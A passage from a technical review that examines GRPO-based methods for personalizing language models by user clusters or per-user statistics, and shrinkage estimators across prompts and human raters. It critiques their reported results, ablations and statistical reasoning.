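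The disparity may instead rise because of how it is measured. A single cluster has no other cluster to compare with, so the 10.1 points in the first row must come from dividing the users some other way. If the other rows compare their own clusters, the gap will grow with the number of clusters even when the policy serves everyone equally well, because each cluster has fewer test questions and there are more chances for an extreme result.

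### What could have produced the gain

P-GRPO changes three things about GRPO. It uses past rewards instead of current ones, it computes statistics by cluster, and it no longer compares answers to the same prompt with each other. The controls partly separate the first two changes. Using past rewards without clusters gained 1.1 points over GRPO, using clusters without past rewards gained 1.8, and using both gained 3.8. All three versions drop the comparison within a prompt, so the experiment can't show whether that change helped or hurt.

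Wang and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their significance tests account for chance in the test questions but not in training. Two of their runs provide a rough check. With fully random labels, all ten running means should settle on the population's mean, making the method nearly the same as P-GRPO with one cluster, yet the two runs differed by 0.96 points. A single pair can't measure run-to-run noise precisely, but it suggests that gaps of about a point are weak evidence of a real difference. Those gaps include the gain from history alone, the gap between P-GRPO and VPL, and all the differences among cluster counts from 5 to 25. The 2.7-point gap between one cluster and ten is harder to attribute to noise, particularly because performance also declined steadily as more users were mislabelled.

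The disparity figures are much less reliable. The same two nearly identical methods had disparities of 10.1 and 18.4 points, so the improvement of 1.2 points over GRPO could easily be chance. Disparity was also lower with one cluster than with ten. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that separate statistics make the policy fairer, although fairness is the main argument for P-GRPO.

Theory suggests that separating these particular clusters should make little difference. If the best-served and worst-served clusters have accuracies of 81.3% and 70.0%, the pooled mean is less than 0.06 from either. Using it instead of each cluster's own mean adds at most 0.0032 to a reward variance of about 0.18, or less than 2%. The two clusters' standard deviations would be 0.39 and 0.46, so dividing by them would give the best-served cluster about 18% more influence than the worst-served, a small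 change that favors the cluster that needs less help. The clusters may have differed more earlier in training, but the final figures don't explain a gain of 2.7 points.

GRPO and P-GRPO also differ in how they weight prompts, a larger difference that is unrelated to users. GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, whereas P-GRPO divides all of a cluster's rewards by nearly the same number. P-GRPO's expected update is therefore close to the gradient of the test metric, average accuracy. Dr. GRPO has the same property but still subtracts the group's mean reward, so it would be the most informative control to add.

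The benchmark is also a weak test of differences in preference. Wang and colleagues used K-means to cluster users by demographics, without data on which films they liked. Every user's reward follows the same right-or-wrong rule, so no user rates more strictly or leniently than another. The clusters can differ only in how predictable their members' choices are.

The paper also reports two sets of accuracies for what appears to be the same test, with four candidates and Qwen3-8B. The main text, in both the earlier and the revised version, gives 63.79% for GRPO and 65.77% for P-GRPO. The additional experiments in the revision give 71.90% and 75.66%. P-GRPO leads by 2.0 points in the first set and 3.8 in the second. Whatever changed between the two sets raised GRPO's accuracy by 8.1 points, about twice the largest gain attributed to P-GRPO. In the first set, P-GRPO stayed ahead when the test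 offered up to 11 candidates.

### Reviews and song descriptions

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the smaller Gemma-2B to write text. The reward measured similarity to a reference text, mainly with ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

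The first task used seven invented music fans, each with a favorite genre, a disliked genre and a writing style. A language model wrote 400 reviews for each fan, half of them positive. The second task used 10,000 book reviews from Goodreads, and the third used song descriptions from KGRec, a music-listening dataset.

| Task | Model | ROUGE-1, GRPO | ROUGE-1, P-GRPO | ROUGE-L, GRPO | ROUGE-L, P-GRPO |
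|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fans | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.362 | 0.376 |
| Invented fans | Gemma-2B | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.371 | 0.380 |
| Goodreads | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.360 | 0.358 |
| Goodreads | Gemma-2B | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.326 | 0.320 |
| KGRec | Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.284 |
| KGRec | Gemma-2B | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.283 | 0.284 |

P-GRPO improved both scores for the invented fans, whose tastes and styles differ by design. On the real data, ROUGE-1 rose clearly only for Qwen3-8B on KGRec, and ROUGE-L either barely changed or fell. P-GRPO's ROUGE-2 for Qwen3-8B on KGRec is 0.107 in the paper's text but 0.086 in its detailed results, compared with 0.079 for GRPO. The 0.107 is also Gemma-2B's score, so it may be a copying error.

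Wang and colleagues clustered the Goodreads reviews by number of stars because the data had no user profiles. The prompt specifies how many stars the policy should give, so the clusters separate kinds of task rather than users. Five-star and one-star reviews fall into different clusters even if one person wrote both.

Two other language models compared the texts from GRPO and P-GRPO without knowing which was which. Across three versions of the instructions, they preferred P-GRPO's text in 50% to 56% of comparisons on KGRec and 67% to 75% on Goodreads. The Goodreads result is surprisingly strong given how little ROUGE changed. P-GRPO may have improved the reviews in ways that word overlap doesn't measure, or it may have changed their style in a way that such judges prefer.

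In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made the invented fans progressively more alike. P-GRPO's average reward fell from 0.657 with the most distinct fans to 0.613 with the most similar. They infer that P-GRPO safely turns into GRPO when clusters overlap, but they report no GRPO runs for this experiment. The inference also conflicts with their observation about a single cluster. If all users are alike, every cluster has the same reward history, and P-GRPO becomes its one-cluster version. That version matches GRPO only if all prompts have the same reward mean and standard deviation.

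### PARPO's two tracks and user anchor

PARPO gives each attempt at a task two rewards, one for general quality and one for how well the attempt matches the user's preferences. It normalizes the two separately before adding them. Without this step, the reward with the wider spread would dominate the sum. For example, if the quality and preference rewards are independent and have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05 within a group, the correlation between their sum and the preference reward is only 0.16. Normalizing them separately and weighting them equally raises that correlation to 0.71.

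The quality track is ordinary GRPO. The preference track uses an "anchor", a running mean mᵤ and variance vᵤ of each user's preference rewards, in which older rewards gradually lose weight. Its baseline is

b = max(group mean, mᵤ − γ√vᵤ)

where γ (gamma) sets how many standard deviations the baseline may fall below the user's usual level. The advantage is the reward minus b, divided by √vᵤ.

User A's earlier hard question illustrates the effect of the maximum. A has a running mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.1, and the four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With γ at 1, the limit is 0.7. This is above the group's mean of 0.5, so the maximum is 0.7 and the advantages are −1, −2, −2 and −3. Each is higher by 1 than P-GRPO would give with A's history, but still negative.

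This rule takes a maximum, so it keeps the baseline from falling too far below the user's usual reward and sets no upper limit, although Zhang and colleagues say it keeps the baseline from drifting too far above that level. The lower limit rarely matters if a user's prompts are equally hard. For normally distributed rewards and γ at 1, the mean reward of four answers falls below it only about 2% of the time. In groups whose mean doesn't fall below the limit, PARPO's preference track differs from GRPO only in dividing by the user's running deviation.

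#### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in a normalized preference advantage is at most

(δᵤ + margin) / (σᵤ + ε)

Here δᵤ is the largest error in the user's running mean, σᵤ is the user's true deviation for the query, and the margin corresponds to γ√vᵤ. The paper states this bound for PARPO, but the proof covers a simpler version whose baseline is always the running mean minus the margin.

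The bound is weaker than it looks. Even if the running mean is perfect, subtracting the margin makes every advantage too high by γ. With γ at 1, that is an error of one standard deviation however much data the user provides, twice the typical error of the mean of an ordinary group of four answers. The bound also requires the running mean to be close to the user's true mean on each query, but PARPO keeps only one running mean for all of a user's queries. On A's hard question, a true mean of 0.5 would make δᵤ 0.3 and the bound 4. As with other claims about bias in GRPO, the error concerns the advantage, not the expected gradient.

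#### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on ETAPP, a set of personal-assistant tasks for 16 invented users, and on a harder version they built. In their third benchmark, SJAgent, an agent advises merchants on a large Chinese wholesale platform. Language models score the attempts on all three. The complete system adds a memory of useful skills and a learned reward model to PARPO. SkillRL, the strongest competitor overall, also reuses skills from earlier successes.

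| Benchmark | Model size | GRPO | SkillRL | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP | 4 billion | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| ETAPP | 8 billion | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| ETAPP-Hard | 4 billion | 0.631 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| ETAPP-Hard | 8 billion | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.798 |
| SJAgent | 4 billion | 0.659 | 0.763 | 0.811 |
| SJAgent | 8 billion | 0.725 | 0.793 | 0.827 |

In a blind comparison on 20 ETAPP tasks, 15 human experts also rated the complete system above SkillRL and two commercial models, with the largest gain in relevance to the user. On SJAgent, though, the 4-billion-parameter system led mainly in the accuracy of its data and the depth of its market analysis. It scored 2.896 out of 4 for fit with the merchant's profile, almost the same as the 2.894 of a competing method without user statistics.

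To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 4-billion-parameter system on ETAPP.

| Change | Personalization (0–5) | Overall score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 0.771 |
| No learned reward model | 4.00 | 0.760 |
| Two tracks without the anchor | 3.90 | 0.725 |
| GRPO instead of PARPO | 3.93 | 0.723 |
| Reward model without its conformity part | 3.72 | 0.721 |
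| Reward model without its interest part | 3.85 | 0.719 |
| No skill memory | 3.66 | 0.701 |

Separating the two tracks improved on GRPO by only 0.002, and adding the anchor brought a further gain of 0.046. This result is the most direct evidence so far for using statistics from individual users. Because the anchor seldom changes the baseline when a user's prompts are similar, the benefit may come mostly from the user's own deviation.

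Other rows in the table make that conclusion less secure. The reward model has one part for a user's own interests and another for the influence of popularity. Removing either part lowered performance about five times as much as removing the whole model. Using only one part may be worse than using no reward model because the scores are misleading, but single runs could also vary by as much as the anchor's apparent effect. Zhang and colleagues report a significant advantage over SkillRL, but give no measure of variation between training runs for the ablations.

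With the skill memory and the learned reward model switched off, PARPO still earned higher rewards during training than GRPO and two GRPO variants on both versions of ETAPP. That gain can't have come from the two disabled components, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the two tracks from that of the anchor.

ETAPP has few users and plenty of data on each. The harder version contains 2,880 training tasks for 16 users, or about 180 per user. With four attempts per task, the number Zhang and colleagues list for SJAgent, each user would supply about 720 rewards in one pass through the data. Shrinkage would then give each user's own statistics a weight close to 1, so an experiment on ETAPP can't show how PARPO would treat a user with only three or four rewards.

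### Amazon's pooled deviation for similar users

PB-GRPO makes a smaller change. It keeps each group's own mean and replaces only the deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / bucket deviation

A bucket contains users with the same hidden preference. Its variance is the average squared distance of its rewards from their own groups' means, so differences in difficulty between users don't increase it. For normally distributed rewards in groups of eight rewards each, the standard error of a variance estimated from one group is 53% of the true variance. Combining four users' groups reduces it to 27%.

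Wang and colleagues at Amazon call GRPO's normalization of each prompt "unbiased but noisy", whereas a different Wang and colleagues at Apple call it biased towards the majority. The Amazon description fits the subtraction of the mean better, since each group of responses already belongs to one user. Dividing by the standard deviation still affects how much influence each user has. If all users in a bucket share one standard deviation, a unit of reward counts equally for each of them, but it counts for more in buckets where rewards vary less.

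The experiment used 128 invented users, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. One user was a shy design student who wanted somebody to listen to her and withdrew if the model started giving advice. The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, saw a description of the user and the conversation so far, but not the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users in conversations of up to eight rounds, then scored how well the policy had satisfied them. After training, Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 100 new users and counted a conversation as successful if its score exceeded 0.70.

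| Method | Mean | Deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Whole batch | Whole batch | 38.5% |
| GRPO | Group | Group | 54.6% |
| PB-GRPO | Group | Bucket | 63.8% |

The paper also lists a "max reward" for each method, which it defines as the highest satisfaction score achieved. The figure for REINFORCE++ is 0.515. That can't be the highest score of any test conversation if 38.5% of them scored above 0.70, but it may be the peak of the average reward during training. PB-GRPO also has the highest max reward, at 0.968 compared with 0.863 for GRPO, and it kept its lead in training reward when Wang and colleagues doubled the run to 400 steps.

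REINFORCE++ and P-GRPO with one cluster both use a shared mean and deviation, but REINFORCE++ did far worse than GRPO here, while P-GRPO with one cluster did slightly better than GRPO on film recommendation. The prompts could explain the difference. Some of the invented users are probably much harder to satisfy than others, so a shared mean would be a poor baseline for many of them. In the film task, answers to the same prompt differ a great deal because each is either right or wrong, so a shared mean may do less harm.

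PB-GRPO's 9-point lead over GRPO is promising but uncertain. With 100 test users, each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points if conversations with the same user tend to turn out alike. Wang and colleagues report one training run per method and acknowledge that no human checked the judge's scores.

The comparison also does not show whether sorting users into buckets by preference matters. PB-GRPO pools the standard deviation, unlike GRPO, and subtracts the group's mean, unlike the version of REINFORCE++ in the comparison. A run that subtracted the group's mean and divided by the whole batch's standard deviation, as another version of REINFORCE++ does, would show whether 32 separate deviations are better than one. Assigning users to buckets at random would be another check, like the random labels in the film experiment.

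## Training runs that use shrinkage across prompts

Several teams have trained language models with statistics partly pooled across prompts or kinds of answer, but not across users. Nearly all the runs use mathematics problems, puzzles or factual questions with one notion of a correct answer. These runs can show whether shrinkage helps a policy learn, but not how it affects users who disagree about what a good answer is.

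For prompts, τ² measures how much their true mean rewards differ, and ω is the weight on a prompt's own mean.

### How the James–Stein baseline works

Zeng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, named their baseline after the James–Stein estimator. Each step of their main runs uses 64 prompts with four answers each. The baseline for one answer is

b = ω × (mean of the prompt's other three answers) + (1 − ω) × (mean of the other 63 prompts)

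The trainer calculates ω from the other 63 prompts too, so the baseline is independent of the sampled answer and the expected gradient stays exact.

For N prompts with G answers each, the baseline's squared error is smallest when

1 − ω = ((N − 1) / N) · V / (τ² + V), with V = σ² / (G − 1)

where σ² is the average variance of rewards within a prompt. This is the usual shrinkage formula with two adjustments. V has G − 1 in it because the prompt's mean omits one answer. The factor (N − 1)/N takes a little weight off the batch mean, which is itself an estimate, and is 0.98 with 64 prompts. The proof assumes no particular distribution of rewards, so it covers right-or-wrong rewards.

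Suppose one of a prompt's four answers is right, rewards on the other prompts average 0.5, and ω is 0.6. For the right answer, the other three rewards average 0, so the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the advantage is +0.8. For each wrong answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, so the baseline is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the advantage is −0.4. Without shrinkage, the advantages would be +1 and −0.33.

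The published code gives the prompt's own mean more weight than the theorem does. It leaves sampling noise in the estimate of τ², and it divides σ² by G instead of G − 1, which understates V by a quarter with four answers and by half with two. Together these choices limit the batch mean's weight to about half. On two puzzle sets where a 7-billion-parameter model solved about 14% of the puzzles, the batch mean's weights were 0.43 and 0.41, close to that limit. If those runs used groups of four, the theorem would put the batch mean's best weight near 0.8.

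Yet when Zeng and colleagues measured the gradient's variance at different fixed shrinkage weights, it was lowest near 0.4. The theorem minimizes the baseline's error, which is only a proxy for the gradient's variance. *V0.5* (2026), which uses a model's prediction of the reward as the prior when a prompt has few answers, proves that the baseline's error bounds the gradient's variance. The two can still be lowest at different weights, so the code's conservative weight might not increase the gradient's variance.

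### What the James–Stein runs found

Zeng and colleagues compared pooled, separate and partly pooled means on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 500 steps and ran each setting with five random seeds.

| Answers per prompt | Other prompts' mean (pooled) | Own prompt's mean (separate) | James–Stein (partly pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
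| 2 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 58.3% | 58.9% |

Partial pooling beat separate means by 0.6 to 1.0 points. In individual runs, each gap was only 1.4 to 2.3 times its standard error, but the average gap of 0.8 points is more than three times its standard error, so the improvement is probably real, though small. Partial pooling also beat GRPO and REINFORCE++ at every group size.

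Accuracy on harder mathematics rose by between 2.3% and 5.5% in relative terms. Two models that read images as well as text improved by 4.4% and 3.8% on geometry problems. The biggest gain was on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% accuracy on the easier puzzles with separate means and 65.8% with shrinkage.

That gain is hard to attribute to the baseline alone. The trainer sampled eight answers per prompt, and at that number, errors in the leave-one-out mean cause only about an eighth of the gradient noise, so even a perfect baseline could remove only that much. On GSM8K, the only task for which Zeng and colleagues report repeated runs, shrinkage with eight answers gained 0.6 points. Luck in a single run may explain much of the difference, although a small early lead could also have grown during training.

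Their measurements of noise show the same contrast between a controlled test and a training run. For the controlled test, they estimated the true gradient of Qwen3-4B-Base from 256 answers to each of 128 questions, then measured how far the gradients from small batches were from it. In a related test on saved versions of the model, they compared baselines with the average of 128 answers per question. With G answers per prompt, the baseline contributes 1/G of the noise, so the predicted reduction in the gradient's variance is the reduction in the baseline's error divided by G.

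| Answers per prompt | Reduction in baseline error | Predicted reduction in gradient variance | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

The prediction is rough but has the right order of magnitude. During four training runs, however, the gradient's variance was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with shrinkage. By the same arithmetic, even a perfect baseline could remove only 25% of the variance with four answers. The policies in those runs had probably diverged, and a policy that answers more consistently has a less noisy gradient whatever its baseline.

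One run used rewards closer to human preferences. Zeng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model fitted to 700,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Shrinkage raised its win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. So the method also works with graded rewards. But a single reward model supplied all the scores, so any differences between raters had disappeared before the trainer calculated a baseline.

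### EBPO and its running average

Han and colleagues, at Meta, call their method Empirical Bayes Policy Optimization (EBPO). It keeps a running mean and variance of all rewards since training began, and a running variance of the groups' means. The baseline is

b = ω × (group's mean) + (1 − ω) × (running mean), with ω = τ² / (τ² + σ²/G)

The trainer subtracts this baseline from each reward. It then subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

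Like the James–Stein code, EBPO leaves sampling noise in τ². Han and colleagues defend this as a way to avoid negative variances and keep ω cautiously high. However, their algorithm also computes σ² from all rewards together, so σ² includes the differences between prompts, which lowers ω. If the true variances are 0.15 within prompts and 0.10 between them, and each prompt has four answers, the correct ω is 0.73 and the algorithm's is 0.69. With this group size, the algorithm's ω settles between 0.5 and 0.8 whatever the true variances are.

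The running mean turns out not to affect the advantages. If all groups are the same size, the average advantage in a batch before the second subtraction is (1 − ω) × (batch mean − running mean). Subtracting it leaves

reward − ω × (group's mean) − (1 − ω) × (batch mean)

EBPO therefore shrinks towards the current batch's mean, as the James–Stein baseline does, and its history affects the estimate only through ω. This avoids the lag of an average that includes rewards from older, weaker policies.

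#### When every answer fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Under EBPO, each answer in such a group has an advantage of −(1 − ω) × (batch mean) before the division, which is −0.15 when ω is 0.7 and half of the batch's answers are correct. Han and colleagues present this as an improvement over the James–Stein baseline, but that baseline also gives these answers a negative advantage.

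They also describe the penalty as heavier for failing an easy task than for failing a hard one. But within a batch, every group that fails completely gets the same penalty, so the penalty reflects a prompt's difficulty only if the prompts in the batch are similarly difficult.

The signal adds less to the expected update than it seems to. Let p be the policy's probability of success on a prompt. Before the division, and treating the batch mean as fixed, the expected update is ∇p multiplied by

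ω(G − 1)/G + (1 − ω)

With four answers and ω at 0.7, this factor is 0.825, compared with 0.75 for the group's mean alone. It doesn't depend on p, so hard prompts gain no more than easy ones, and raising the learning rate by 10% would have the same effect. For a prompt with p = 0.1 in a batch that averages 0.5, groups that fail completely contribute 0.109 of the 0.825. Nearly all the rest comes from groups with both successes and failures, which contribute 0.716, compared with 0.75 with the group's mean alone. If the policy can never solve the prompt, the updates away from failed answers cancel on average and add only noise.

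The signal could still help by changing the path of training. Making repeated failures less likely shifts probability to answers the policy has not tried, and a high baseline prevented early commitment in the three-choice problem of Chung and colleagues. Policies trained with EBPO did keep their answers more varied than those trained with GRPO. Han and colleagues offer a proof of this, but the baseline cancels out of it. The proof depends on dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of each group's, so it does not show that shrinkage contributes to the variety.

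#### Group size

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | EBPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7% | 64.4% | +5.7 |
| 8 | 54.3% | 65.5% | +11.3 |
| 16 | 63.2% | 64.6% | +1.5 |
| 32 | 62.9% | 62.4% | −0.5 |

EBPO's lead over GRPO disappears in large groups, as theory predicts. But theory also predicts that the lead should be biggest with four answers per prompt, and the biggest lead, 11.3 points, came with eight. Much of that lead is due to a weak GRPO run, since GRPO scored lower with eight answers than with four. Han and colleagues repeated each evaluation 32 times but don't report repeated training runs.

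With four answers per prompt, the gains on other models were smaller. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 9.0% to 10.0%, and Qwen3-14B improved from 59.9% to 61.8%. The 61.8% is the average of Qwen3-14B's five scores, but the paper prints 61.35%. DAPO reached 61.3% on the same model.

EBPO also differs from GRPO in its divisor, so these results don't isolate the effect of shrinkage. A run with ω fixed at 1, which is the REINFORCE++ variant that keeps the group's mean, would separate the effects of the two changes.

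#### Sorting the data by topic or difficulty

Those runs presented the problems grouped by topic. Another language model had sorted them into nine topics, such as geometry and probability. Shuffling the data lowered EBPO's average from 64.4% to 60.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 61.8% to 59.9% for Qwen3-14B.

Sorting by topic more likely helps through the batch mean than through the running mean, which Han and colleagues argue can adapt to each topic when the data is sorted. A running mean that weights all past rewards equally would adapt slowly, and theirs cancels out anyway. But when a batch comes mostly from one topic, its mean is a better target for the prompts in it, just as a cluster's mean can be a better target for a user than the population's. Sorting may also help for reasons unrelated to shrinkage, but they report no GRPO run on shuffled data that would show how much.

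Han and colleagues also sorted problems from easy to hard, using the untrained model's success rate over 16 attempts. With this order and groups of four, EBPO beat GRPO on Qwen3-8B by 4.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.0 points on the 2025 AIME. They consider ordinary group normalization sufficient for the easier benchmarks.

### Stratified GRPO's fixed blend

Stratified GRPO, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in October 2025, sorts eight answers to a question by number of searches. It then blends two normalized advantages instead of two means:

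advantage = α × (advantage within the category) + (1 − α) × (advantage within the whole group)

They set α by hand, at 0.6 for a base model with 3 billion parameters and 0.8 for the version tuned to follow instructions.

The blend is necessary because eight answers leave some categories nearly empty. Suppose seven answers use one search and fail, while the eighth uses three searches and succeeds. Normalizing within categories gives every answer an advantage of zero, because the success is the only answer in its category and the failures all have the same reward. Normalizing across the whole group gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With α at 0.6, the blend gives +1.06 and −0.15.

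The ablation compares the chosen α with the two extremes. The figures are average accuracies on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| α | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (whole group) | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.6 for the base model, 0.8 for the tuned one | 41.6% | 40.5% |
| 1 (category only) | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The blend was best for both models, but two hand-picked values of α are too few to show how sensitive the method is to it. The largest gain over GRPO was 11.3 points, for the instruction-tuned model, whose training collapsed under GRPO. Compared with the category-only version, blending added 4.9 points for the base model and 0.6 for the instruction-tuned one. The base model's gains were almost entirely on questions that require combining several facts. It learned to make about 2.5 searches per question, while the GRPO-trained policy stayed at around one. The version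 of the paper presented at ICML 2026 adds benchmarks for longer research tasks, on which Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 12.6 points.

Blending also restores the signal about how often to search, which is lost when the means are separate. The ablation can't distinguish this benefit from that of reduced noise. There is no such signal for users, so blending user and population statistics might help less.

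### Three ways to set the weight

| Method | Where the weight comes from | Adjusts to the number of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| James–Stein baseline | The rest of the current batch | Yes |
| EBPO | All rewards since training began | Yes |
| Stratified GRPO | A value set by hand for each model | No |

Estimating the batch mean's weight from each batch keeps it up to date. In the GSM8K runs, this weight fell during training as the policy's answers became more consistent. The estimate requires many prompts per batch, but 64 are probably enough, since the weight doesn't need to be exact. With 64 prompts, the estimated spread of the prompts' means would have a standard error of about 18% if those means were normally distributed.

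EBPO's estimate is steadier but slower to change. Early groups have lower means than late ones because the policy improves during training, and the estimate includes this improvement as if it were a difference between prompts.

A fixed α is the same whether a category has one answer or seven. If 0.6 is right for four answers, the shrinkage formula would give 0.27 for one and 0.72 for seven.

A trainer can avoid that problem without estimating anything by counting the broader mean as a fixed number of answers. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, calls this number κ. The mean of K other results from the same group gets a weight of K/(K + κ), and the best κ is σ²/τ². For K = 4, the estimated squared error was 0.23 with the group's own mean and 0.16 with the broader mean alone. The mixture had an error of 0.10, whether κ was estimated from the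 data or fixed at 4.

### From prompts to users

Shrinkage is useful across users for the same reasons it is useful across prompts. Many users supply only a few rewards each, and a trainer with enough users can estimate how much the average reward differs between them.

The trainer can't simply replace prompts with users in the James–Stein baseline. If 64 users each send one prompt in a batch, the groups' means reflect differences between both users and prompts. The trainer would need several prompts from the same user to separate the two, so it would have to keep a history, as EBPO does.

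Every prompt in these runs has the same number of answers, so a single shrinkage weight works for all prompts. Users need separate weights because some appear more often than others, so Stratified GRPO's fixed α is a poor fit for them.

A more basic difference is that users may want different things even when their average rewards are the same. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues offers a partial analogy. They combined Knights and Knaves with Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, using versions that the model solved about equally often. Giving the batch mean a weight of 0.4 reduced the gradient's variance by 14.7% on the first puzzle and 11.8% on the second, but by only 5.3% on the mixture. This is probably because the two puzzles' gradients point in different directions, which adds noise that no baseline can remove. The shrinkage formula uses only the size of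 rewards, so it would treat two users with the same average reward and opposite tastes identically. The analogy is partial because a policy can learn both puzzles, but it can't satisfy both users with one answer if the prompt doesn't distinguish them.

Users may also be far from exchangeable, and shrinkage gives poor estimates for those who differ most from the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes the same risk for an experimental treatment that is truly far better than the others. An occasional bad baseline is acceptable for prompts if it lowers the average error, since the aim is accuracy over the whole set, but with users the same errors could repeatedly fall on one minority.

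No published training run appears to shrink users' means or standard deviations inside GRPO. In the nearest methods, Wang and colleagues at Apple keep separate statistics for each cluster, and Zhang and colleagues keep them for each user. Zhang and colleagues also divide the error of pooled normalization into the part caused by using the wrong mean and the part caused by using the wrong standard deviation. A trainer could shrink both statistics, but would need a separate weight for each. The James–Stein baseline provides a weight only for the mean, and its runs don't divide by a standard deviation.

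## Human rating data: calibrating each rater with shrinkage

Raj tested partial pooling on ratings from real people using PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), a method that appeared in June 2026 and predicts the score a particular person will give an answer. PEBS learns a correction from each rater's past scores and moves it towards the population's correction. Most of the results concern the accuracy of predicted scores, not the behavior of a trained policy.

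### One line per rater

Raj first trains a single reward model on everybody's preferences, then models the score that rater j gives an answer as a straight line:

score = αⱼ × (model's reward) + βⱼ + noise

The slope αⱼ is the number of points on the rater's scale that correspond to one unit of reward. The offset βⱼ sets the rater's general level. If the trainer centers the rewards on the rater's own average, the offset is the rater's average score.

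PEBS shrinks the slope and the offset, each with its own weight ω. For n ratings with noise variance σ², the sampling variance is σ²/n for the offset and σ²/(n × v) for the slope, where v is the variance of the model's rewards across the answers the rater scored. The slope estimate is therefore unreliable if those answers all earned similar rewards.

The main test uses PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants wrote their own prompts, rated answers from up to four language models, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. They rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. Raj's analysis covers 1,394 of these raters, who each gave between 6 and 144 ratings, with an average of about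 49.

### Pooled, separate and partly pooled corrections

Raj fitted the corrections to four fifths of each rater's scores and predicted the rest, rotating until every score had been predicted. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical prediction error, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Correction | Error | Reduction from pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | – |
| One line for everybody (pooled) | 25.52 | – |
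| One line per rater (separate) | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Shrunken line per rater (partly pooled) | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Separating the raters produces about four fifths of the reduction in error, and shrinkage adds the remaining 1.6 percentage points. Together they lower the error by only 2.2 points on the scale, leaving 23 points, but the improvement is well established. The 95% confidence interval for the total reduction is 7.59% to 9.42%.

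Offsets matter much more than slopes. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes. Shrunken offsets alone also do better than fitting a full separate line for each rater, because the separate slopes add more noise than information. The gain from offsets appears even if the model's rewards are shuffled, since estimating a rater's average score doesn't require a reward model.

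The size of the gain is consistent with shrinkage theory. Raj estimates the between-rater variance of the offsets at 115.7 and the standard deviation of the noise at 23.5. The break-even point between using a rater's own offset and using the population's is therefore 23.5²/115.7, or about 4.8 ratings. Most PRISM raters have given far more ratings than that, so shrinkage can add little.

| Ratings from the rater | Weight on the rater's own offset |
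|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 49 | 0.91 |
| 144 | 0.97 |

These weights may be slightly too low because the noise figure is the spread around the pooled line, which includes some of the differences between raters.

The gains were smaller on stricter tests. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj fitted the corrections to each rater's earlier scores and predicted the later ones, and 5.88% when Raj tested them on whole conversations left out of the fit. The second figure is the better guide to new prompts. Scores within a conversation share a topic and often a model, so a random split lets the offset pick up some effects specific to that conversation. P-GenRM, a method that learns prototypes of users, reached 8.13% on the same test.

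### Raters with few scores

Raj also limited the number of scores available from each rater. Separate lines did not match the pooled line until each rater had 20 ratings, while shrunken lines did better than the pooled line from 5 ratings onward. At around 3 ratings, shrinkage did worse than pooling, so Raj recommends using the pooled line until a rater has given at least 5 ratings.

Fitting a separate line for each rater takes so many ratings because it requires estimating a slope as well as an offset. For the raters with the noisiest slopes, the sampling variance of the slope is about four times the true variance between raters. If such a rater has given 6 ratings, the break-even for the slope is about 24 ratings, five times as many as for the offset.

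The dip near 3 ratings needs a different explanation. Raj attributes it to the trade-off between bias and variance in ω, but with the correct variances that trade-off can't make shrinkage worse than pooling on average. It can when the variances are estimates. Partial pooling has a larger average error than pooling when

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ² > τ², which simplifies to ω > 2τ² / (τ² + V)

The right-hand side is twice the best weight, so shrinkage does worse than pooling only if it gives the rater's own data more than twice the best weight. With 3 ratings, the best weight on a noisy slope is about 0.11, so a weight of 0.23 would already do worse than pooling. Overestimating the slopes' between-rater variance by a factor of 2.3 would be enough to cause this.

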